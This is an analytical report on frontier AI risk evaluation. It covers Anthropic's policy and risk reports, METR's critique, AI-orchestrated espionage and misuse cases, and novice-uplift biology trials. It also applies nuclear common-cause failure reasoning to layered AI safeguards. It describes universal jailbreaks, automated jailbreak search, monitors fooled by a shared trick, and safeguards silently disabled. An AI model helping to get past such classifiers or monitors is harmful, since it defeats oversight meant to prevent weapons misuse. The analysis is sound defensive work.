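Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, keeps the ASL-3 protections, or something at least as strong, against help with known chemical and biological weapons. For more serious dangers, it replaces numbered safety levels with a call for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. The burden of proof stays on the developer, but Anthropic now presents this standard as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

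In the worked example, this is the claim that M is smaller when attackers can use a rival's model instead. It is the marginal-risk argument from the gpt-oss release and has the same weakness, which is that every developer can make it at once. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to approve the risk report, which must also cover the absolute level of risk.

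These risk reports assess a model together with its safeguards, so they address a different question from the one Anthropic asked about Opus 4. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, "with substantial uncertainty". To check such a rating, a reader has to judge the tests, the safeguards and the reasoning that connects them.

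### Right for reasons not given

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR examined in detail Anthropic's claim in the February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. The review did not cover biology.

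Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was almost zero. That answer would be almost useless in the worked example, where safeguards are worthwhile at a 1% chance. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

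Five participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then said that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but it pointed out that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result. It also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it.

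METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It was persuaded largely by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model.

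## Real attackers and novices: checking the assumed user

Months of public use helped persuade METR that Opus 4.6 was not automating dangerous research. Evidence from real users can also show whether evaluators have assumed the right attacker. Anthropic assumed a novice with some scientific training in its biology tests, while OpenAI assumed a skilled team with a seven-figure computing budget in its gpt-oss study. Anthropic has since described many of the attackers it caught, and researchers have watched novices attempt biology tasks with and without AI.

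### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic found that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group went after roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

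Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign, according to Anthropic. In one example, an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. The operators had to check its results because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

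AISI's cyber ranges measure what a model can do alone. A model that gets stuck there gets no help, but a real operator could fix the problem in ten minutes. Even a test with a large token budget may therefore underestimate what a model can do with a skilled person. Working with a model also lets the same staff run five to ten times as many attacks, if people supply only 10 to 20% of the effort and Claude does work they would otherwise have done themselves.

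The group mostly used standard, freely available security tools. It focused its own development on a scaffold that connected those tools to Claude and carried the attack from one session to the next. So its main technical effort went into elicitation, much as evaluators assume.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own records. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so the 80 to 90% figure may be too high if the group did other work elsewhere. Anthropic also first reported that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the day after publication to thousands of requests, often several per second.

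### How much effort attackers make

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that the espionage group's way of working has spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated. Anyone can now download a ready-made scaffold that does much of the same job.

A Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations had automated so much of its work that its operators stepped in mainly to refine the automation. A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and kept AI agents searching for software flaws around the clock. One line of this work produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, and the group tested its attacks on private copies of the products. A lone activist broke into at least four websites.

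The activist's campaign lasted a month and relied entirely on stolen access keys. Some criminals also switched to keys they had stolen from their victims, and used one key for about three weeks. An evaluator who budgets $10,000 for an attacker's computation assumes that the attacker pays for it, but an attacker with a stolen key may be limited instead by how long the owner takes to notice.

The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims couldn't be verified. That is a fair criticism of much of the September report, but this time Anthropic published technical traces for several cases. Microsoft had also described one of the Russian group's methods in July.

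The cases suggest that technical skill matters less than it used to, and some statistical evidence supports this. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They scored each account's risk from the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The 2025 espionage group got the maximum score, although dozens of medium-risk attackers used a similar range of techniques, and Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's scaffold. However, the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

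### Who gets caught

Anthropic can describe only the attackers it catches. Suppose 1,000 people misuse its model, 100 of them careful and 900 careless, and it catches 5% of the careful ones and 50% of the careless ones. It will find 5 careful attackers and 450 careless ones, so careful attackers will make up about 1% of its cases, although they are 10% of the total. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer won't appear in those cases at all.

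The choice of cases to publish can bias the evidence in the other direction. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel activity for its September report and warns that these cases aren't typical. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify the attacker's techniques, which probably over-represents people who used Claude a lot.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Guru and colleagues studied attackers over the year ending in March 2026, and the share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. To explain all of it, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching the riskier attackers, relative to the low-risk ones. That would be a big improvement in six months, but nobody can rule it out without knowing how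 many attackers Anthropic missed.

A misuse report is therefore most useful as a lower bound on what attackers are willing and able to do, and it quickly goes out of date. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The report doesn't show what the same groups could do with the stronger Fable and Mythos models.

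### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

Controlled trials avoid this selection problem because researchers choose the participants and can compare people who have AI with similar people who don't. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Two trials published in February 2026 measured how much such models help novices.

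Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety filters. Over eight weeks, the volunteers attempted five tasks that together imitate the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks.

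*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks, with no laboratory work.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Time available | Up to 156 hours | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| Measure | Completed the three central tasks | Accuracy |
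| With AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Effect of AI (95% confidence interval) | Success rate 0.79 times as high (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |

The laboratory finding of no difference is uncertain because only nine people completed the central tasks. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

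Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit is therefore more likely than not, but the trial did not establish one.

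The computer trial found a much larger effect. Novices with AI were about 3.4 times as accurate as novices without it. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for the experts and 5.1% for the novices without AI.

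Nearly 90% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence about safeguards than it sounds, because the novices were answering test questions rather than asking for help with a weapon.

Volunteers also differ from attackers in ways that could make a study underestimate or overestimate what attackers can do. Hong and colleagues paid their volunteers by the hour and didn't let them study outside the sessions. An attacker might be much more determined and take longer. But the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. The models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk.

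### Why an expert score may not help a novice

A model's answers can help with a laboratory task only as far as the user can carry them out. Suppose a novice finds correct instructions for one step 60% of the time online and 90% of the time with a model, and carries out correct instructions successfully 20% of the time. The model then raises the novice's success rate from 12% to 18%. A model that always gave correct instructions could raise it only to 20%, unless it also improved the novice's technique.

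A written test requires only correct answers. The questions in the computer trial were also hard to answer from the internet alone, so the models had plenty of opportunity to help. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn a manual skill better by watching someone than by reading about it.

Novices may also fail to use a model as well as they could. On a molecular biology test in the computer trial, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while a model working alone scored 49.2%, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Copying was riskier in the laboratory, because the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and a novice may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that people who used the models more succeeded more often at growing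 cells.

Written plans, which come between test questions and laboratory work, show a similar gap. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with and without an AI model, and had specialists grade the plans. Some plans in every field contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

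### Skilled users rather than novices

The five biology cases in Anthropic's September report involved scientists, not novices. Their research on viruses or toxins could serve either medicine or weapons, and they had bypassed Anthropic's limits on where people can use its models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* notes that Anthropic does not claim the scientists intended harm.

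One of the scientists exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters limited this work to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

These cases suggest that assuming a novice user is too narrow in biology. A trained scientist already has the manual skills that the laboratory volunteers lacked, and can recognise a bad answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that even people with basic university biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions. Hong and colleagues did not find that experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but most of their volunteers had very little experience. The cases don't show that novices aren't trying, because a novice who gives up after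 a filter blocks the first request may never be reported.

In cybersecurity, the five criminals in the Larch example now look too weak. They had $10,000 and a public scaffold, whereas some real groups built their own scaffolds, stole computing power and kept going for weeks. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, which may have been more than necessary, since much of what Anthropic observed required persistence and good engineering rather than a huge budget. But Anthropic could not have seen anyone retraining an open-weight model, so we can't tell from its cases whether OpenAI's assumption was too strong.

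### The case for measuring uplift directly

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that developers should routinely run experiments with people to measure uplift on harmful tasks. Benchmarks test the model without a user, expert reviewers judge its answers but don't try to act on them, and attempts to get round its refusals usually end once it gives a harmful answer.

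Vaccaro and colleagues propose comparing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Their main measure is the uplift ratio that Anthropic used for Opus 4. For the novices on the Virology Capabilities Test, it is 27.7 / 5.1, or about 5.4. The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead when few people succeed without AI. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% are both fivefold, but the second produces ten times as many extra successes. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a small trial, an infinite ratio may mean little, because a few failures can't show that the true success rate is zero.

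Trials also need to be large enough to detect the effects that matter. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift, and give fivefold as an example. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, a rough calculation shows that detecting a fivefold uplift would take about 45 people per group. The trial had enough people for that, but it would have needed about 440 per group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling, with each person spending up to 156 hours in the laboratory.

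A doubling could still matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of this trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, a developer worried about smaller increases in outbreak risk would need to detect an uplift well below fivefold.

Vaccaro and colleagues also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. A developer should instead set a limit in advance and show that the uplift falls below it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares plans by novices who used Reflection's model, Beam, with plans by novices who used a rival model, Kimi K3. It acknowledges that the trial was small, that it had a significant outlier and that its result was not statistically significant, but still concludes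 that neither model offered novices material uplift. Such a trial can't support that conclusion, and comparing two models doesn't show what novices could have done without either.

For ethical reasons, even a large trial has to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that performance on a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks, with an R² above 0.25, for example. A substitute that barely met that threshold would leave nearly three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained.

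Human trials are slow, and that is harder to fix. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how uplift depends on benchmark scores. Developers could then forecast a new model's uplift and run human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. So far, few trials are available for making that estimate, and models with similar benchmark scores gave novices very different amounts of help in the laboratory and at the computer.

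## Nuclear regulation: how many simultaneous failures to assume

Misuse reports and trials with novices help evaluators decide what kind of user to assume, but they are little help in estimating how many of a developer's safeguards will fail at the same time. The testers who switched off all of Larch's safeguards in effect assumed that they would all fail at once. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards makes the opposite assumption, that each one fails independently. Nuclear regulators have been choosing between these extremes since the 1950s.

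### The worst credible accident

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged the first commercial reactors case by case. In 1956, the chairman of its advisory committee told Congress that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment" (Walker and Wellock 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). Reviewers based this judgement on the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident they thought could really happen. For American commercial reactors, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, attention settled on a break in a major pipe, which would drain the core's cooling water.

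In 1957, an AEC study estimated that such a break could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) also failed. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that the AEC polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Based largely on this guess, the AEC treated the combination as not "credible", meaning too unlikely to design for.

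Regulators now speak of design-basis accidents, which *Operational Reactor Safety* (Kadak, 2008) defines as accidents that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public. Engineers calculate what would happen under pessimistic assumptions and compare the result with fixed limits, such as a maximum fuel temperature. They can then pass or fail the plant without estimating how likely the accident is.

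### One failure at a time

Designers also have to decide how many backups are enough. Johnson, in *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, gives the example of choosing between two, three or four emergency cooling systems. Under the single-failure criterion, the plant must cope with the accident plus the failure of any one safety component. If cooling the core takes two pumps, for example, the plant needs three. The AEC's draft rules of 1965 applied the criterion to the equipment that shuts a reactor down, and the 1967 draft extended it to electric power and cooling.

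In its 2005 letter *Draft Commission Paper on “Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion”*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that looking for the most damaging single failure makes engineers study a design's weaknesses systematically, and has generally led to robust plants. But the criterion has not always made safety systems reliable enough. The Committee listed several things that backups alone may not prevent, including failures with a common cause, damage to equipment in the same place, and repeated human error. Regulators had added separate rules for some of these, such as a total loss of alternating-current power. The criterion can also require backups that do little to reduce risk. When analysts removed backups from their models of various plants, the estimated risk of core damage rose sharply for some systems and barely changed for others.

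Until 1966, regulators counted on containment to hold whatever else went wrong. That year, reviewers of two large new reactors realised that if the emergency cooling failed, the molten core might breach the containment, so a failure of one layer could destroy the next. General Electric (GE) wanted to solve this by making the cooling extremely redundant. An adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) replied that GE undervalued "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective", but an AEC task force endorsed the industry's solution. From then on, regulators had to argue that a disaster was very improbable rather than impossible.

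Estimates of how often an emergency shutdown would fail differed widely. In 1969, a consultant named E. P. Epler estimated that shutdown systems fail about once in 1,000 attempts. Each plant typically had one disturbance a year that might require a shutdown, so 1,000 reactors could expect one failure a year. GE put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, called GE's numbers "fake probabilities". Epler had allowed for causes that could disable several parts at once, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect in every copy of a part. A defect of this kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. A figure as low as GE's is hard to reach without multiplying failure rates as if the failures were independent.

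### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972, the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the chance of a major accident. His team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a leak, and branches at each protection according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one protection and works back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. With a failure rate for each part, analysts can add up the chances of thousands of routes to a meltdown.

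The AEC expected to confirm its estimate that the chance of a meltdown was one in a million per reactor per year. The 1974 draft study instead put it at one in 17,000. For 100 reactors, that means one meltdown every 170 years on average, rather than every 10,000. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, while regulators had designed their rules around more dramatic accidents.

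When the final study came out in 1975, critics attacked its calculations and objected that its summary compared very uncertain reactor risks with well-measured ones such as plane crashes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, partly rejected the study in 1979. Later that year, a series of equipment failures and human errors led to the accident at Three Mile Island. Although the study's numbers were shaky, its reputation recovered because it had identified key weaknesses behind the accident.

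### The arithmetic of shared failures

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several protections. Engineers often measure the problem with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose causes also disable its backups. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the beta factor as still the default approach in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

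Suppose that three protections each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in a million. Now suppose that 10% of the failures are shared. A single cause then defeats all three protections 0.1% of the time. For n protections that each fail with probability p, and a beta factor of β, the chance that they all fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

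Here the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than one in a million, so the protections fail together about once in 1,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two protections | Three protections | Four protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When 10% of failures have a shared cause, a fourth protection adds almost no safety. Cutting that share to 1% helps as much as making every protection ten times more reliable. Getting within even a factor of two of one in a million would require shared causes to account for no more than one failure in 10,000. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) suggests making protections less alike, for example by having them measure different things or giving them separate power sources.

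The formula is pessimistic in assuming that a shared cause always defeats every protection. Suppose instead that a shared cause defeats each pair of the three protections once in 1,000 times, but no single cause defeats all three. If each protection still fails 1% of the time, all three fail together only about once in 36,000 times. An engineer therefore can't work out how often the whole group will fail together just from how often pairs do.

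### Fukushima

In March 2011, the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan lost its external power lines, its emergency generators and several backup batteries in the same disaster. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses the tsunami that struck the plant as its example of a common-cause failure. It argues that the owner should have waterproofed some of the equipment or moved it to higher ground. The water would also have reached any extra generators installed in the same place.

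A rule can require power supplies to be independent without ensuring that they are. The American rule on electric power, reproduced by What is Nuclear, requires on-site supplies to have "sufficient independence, redundancy, and testability" to work despite a single failure. An inspector can easily count generators, but to judge whether they are independent, someone first has to think of the events, such as a flood, that could disable them all at once.

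Regulators can also add the combination to their list. Under the NRC's *Standard Review Plan*, applicants describe how a plant would survive a blackout "of a specified duration". This covers the loss of several power supplies at once, whatever the cause, but the result depends on the specified duration, much as a cyber test's result depends on its token limit.

### Fixed scenarios or probabilities

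The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer argued in 1967 that the line between credible and incredible accidents was not logical. He proposed that regulators consider the whole range of accidents and require larger ones to be less likely. This approach can include combinations of failures that a fixed list leaves out, and it shows which backups are worth paying for.

Nobody can check the smallest probabilities against operating experience. Around 1970, AEC staff had an informal goal of no more than a one in 10 million chance per reactor-year for any single accident scenario. By the same calculation as for the fifty failed cyberattacks, showing this at 95% confidence would take about 30 million reactor-years without the accident, or 30,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The probability therefore has to come from a model, and models can give very different results. In the mid-1960s, one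 estimate for the AEC allowed for a major accident as often as once in 500 years of operation, while another estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion.

Testing a plant against fixed scenarios doesn't require such numbers. An outsider can check whether the plant passes, and a scenario counts even if it is unlikely. But someone has to choose the scenarios, and wishful thinking can distort that choice too. In the 1960s, an industry group saw no need for research into extreme accidents because a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur".

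In practice, regulators use both fixed scenarios and probabilistic analysis. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found a mixture of the two in all five industries it examined. In nuclear power, fixed scenarios set a minimum standard, and probabilistic analysis is used to look for dangerous interactions. In aviation, an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens.

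In March 2026, the NRC approved Part 53, a set of licensing rules that K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes as a voluntary alternative to the existing ones. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, applicants under Part 53 must assess risks systematically, usually with probabilities, instead of relying on standard assumptions such as a single failure. The NRC says this could significantly reduce the time and cost of licensing. The savings may be sensible where backups add little safety, but the approach relies more on estimates that are hard to check.

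### What AI researchers have borrowed

*Safety Cases* (2024) applies this reasoning to AI agents monitored by other AI models. Developers would first show that independent failures are so rare that they are unlikely to coincide and cause harm. They would then have to rule out failures with a shared cause, such as an agent finding one trick that fools every monitor. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) borrows the nuclear method more directly but uses broad bands of likelihood and severity because data are scarce. Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to combine fixed guarantees with probabilities, as other industries do, though they acknowledge that guarantees are hard to give for systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

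Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time. If the layers fail independently, all ten fail at once one time in 10 billion. If they always fail together, they do so one time in ten, so the other nine layers add nothing. Dung and Mai also compare seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended. The three that are easiest to adopt share almost all their weaknesses, such as relying on good work being easier for people or models to judge than to produce. The comparison is theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory.

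The few available measurements also suggest that failures are often shared. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3% of their tasks, compared with 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. If the agents were equally reliable, each failed on about 38% of tasks, and when one failed, the other also failed about 95% of the time. Using models from different companies reduced the correlation but did not eliminate it.

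Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, start from an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. They convert this into a beta factor of up to about 0.46. The expected range under IEC 61508 for electronic systems built to differ from one another is roughly 0.005 to 0.05. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the comparison only indicative, because the judges were grading text rather than auditing. Developers cannot determine the beta factor of their own safeguards from any of these studies, but the results make independence a poor default assumption.

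Protections can fail together even if they have no parts in common. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. According to later theory, this happened because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose three filters each miss 9.1% of the hardest tenth of requests and 0.1% of the rest. Each filter misses 1% overall, but all three miss about one request in 13,000, rather than one in a million.

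### Attackers who search for the gap

Unlike a tsunami, an attacker can choose where to strike. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of attack, and each of three protections misses ten of them. If one kind gets past all three, a user who picks a kind at random has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through. An attacker who can try every kind is certain to get through and can tell others how. Monitoring that cuts attackers off after a few failures preserves some of the benefit of the 1-in-1,000 chance, as it does for cyberattacks.

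Ghanem and Al-Bander's model shows a similar gap. When an outside firm audits an AI agent with a model from the same family, the firm reports an average of 29% of the faults the agent missed, across four types. If an adversary chooses the type, the figure falls to 9%. These results come from assumed inputs, not measurements, but they illustrate why an average failure rate can be the wrong measure of security. A fixed list of scenarios has a related problem, because an attacker can look for a scenario that isn't on it.

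AI developers also have much less experience to draw on. The NRC has collected data on common-cause failures by type of component, as Idaho National Laboratory's *System and Component Descriptions, Boundaries, and Failure Modes* shows. AI safeguards are new, and a failure rate measured on one version may not hold for the next. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the classical probabilistic method assumes people can broadly identify in advance how a system will fail. Ee and colleagues add that reactors come in a few well-understood designs and that operators can bring them to a safe state by shutting them down. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot shut the model down in the same way.

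On the other hand, a developer can attack its own safeguards thousands of times, which nuclear engineers can't do with reactor meltdowns. It could adapt the single-failure criterion by switching off each safeguard in turn and attacking the rest. With ten safeguards, that would take 10 rounds of testing, or 45 to switch off every possible pair. These tests would show whether the system depends too heavily on one or two safeguards. Testers would also have to attack the system with every safeguard switched on to find out whether a single attack can defeat them all.

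## Anthropic's biological safeguards: can layers be counted as independent?

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it used several safeguards to stop its models from helping anyone with a biological weapon. None was perfect, so the case for safety depended on how often they would fail together. In August 2026, the company disclosed that the most important safeguard had been off for about 50,000 people for eleven months. The setting that turned it off also turned off the log that might have exposed the problem.

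### What an attacker has to get past

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assumes an attacker with a basic technical background, working alone or in a small team. Making a weapon would take such an attacker months, and Anthropic expects them to need dozens of answers over that time. Since a trick that works once would be little help, they would need a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on almost any question about the weapon without making the answers worse.

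The models' trained refusals are a weak barrier because anyone can find jailbreaks online that work on most AI models. Anthropic relies much more on blocking classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic grants exemptions to vetted users, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company and a few hundred other people, not counting government users with security clearances.

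Other safeguards work more slowly. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, hires firms to search criminal markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, and fixes weaknesses as it learns of them. It had also planned to check past conversations with classifiers that could run more slowly than the ones used for blocking. By February 2026 it had given this low priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. Its investigators still catch some misuse after the fact, including the biology cases in its September 2026 threat report.

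An attacker has to get past the refusals and the classifiers, still get good answers, and keep using the same method for weeks before Anthropic finds and fixes it. Anthropic reasons similarly about attackers who buy a jailbreak. Someone would have to be selling one only to buyers who keep it from Anthropic, and the attacker would have to be one of those buyers and accept the risk of getting caught. Anthropic thinks this combination is unlikely. That is reasonable for a lone novice, but an attacker with good criminal contacts is more likely to meet all these conditions, so multiplying a separate probability for each would understate the risk.

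Timing raises the same problem. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it knew of none since the classifiers' launch. But even at an average of one day in ten, an attacker could get five weeks of uninterrupted help if one jailbreak worked for that long and nothing worked for the next 45 weeks, whereas scattered days would keep interrupting the attacker's access. Anthropic acknowledges that the jailbreaks its testers found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

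### From a hundred hackers to two days of computing

The bounty programme averaged more than 100 active hackers a month between May 2025 and February 2026. They tried to get informative answers to eight harmful questions, and some succeeded. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks by its February report. Most of the jailbreaks seemed to make the model's answers worse, sometimes much worse, although the company had done only limited testing of this.

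Government specialists also found weaknesses, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several versions of the classifiers. One of their findings led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the fault. The testers had help that few attackers would get, including internal documents and a live view of the classifiers' scores. thezvi concludes from the August 2026 risk report that AISI is much better than Anthropic's other channels at finding new jailbreaks, and doubts that even AISI is close to the limit of what is possible.

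The best safeguards have become harder for human experts to break. For some kinds of harmful request, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a fortyfold difference in the effort experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. But according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and attributed the differences in robustness mainly to how much work each company had put into its defences.

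Expert hours became a less useful measure during 2026 because testers automated the search for jailbreaks. In February, AISI announced that it had a technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In an October update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic compared its automated system with the hackers who entered its bounties between April and September. Across the eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

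The tester had improved, so this doesn't mean that the classifiers got worse. A better tester also helps Anthropic find weaknesses before attackers do. But a safeguard that withstands a hundred people for a month may still fail within two days against a well-built program. An outsider would have to run such a program through accounts that Anthropic can close, which provides some protection.

The number of successful attacks also depends on how success is defined. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and that the company replied that it was not a real one. Someone who finds a trick that gets one forbidden answer can see it as a failure of the safeguards, even if the trick is of little use to the attacker Anthropic has in mind.

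### Eleven months without the classifiers

To help train its models, Anthropic uses outside companies that supply people to talk to the models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, which gives the fullest account of the failure, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through these human-feedback platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the new safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

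The cause was a flag intended for internal use. It switched off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have detected, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer.

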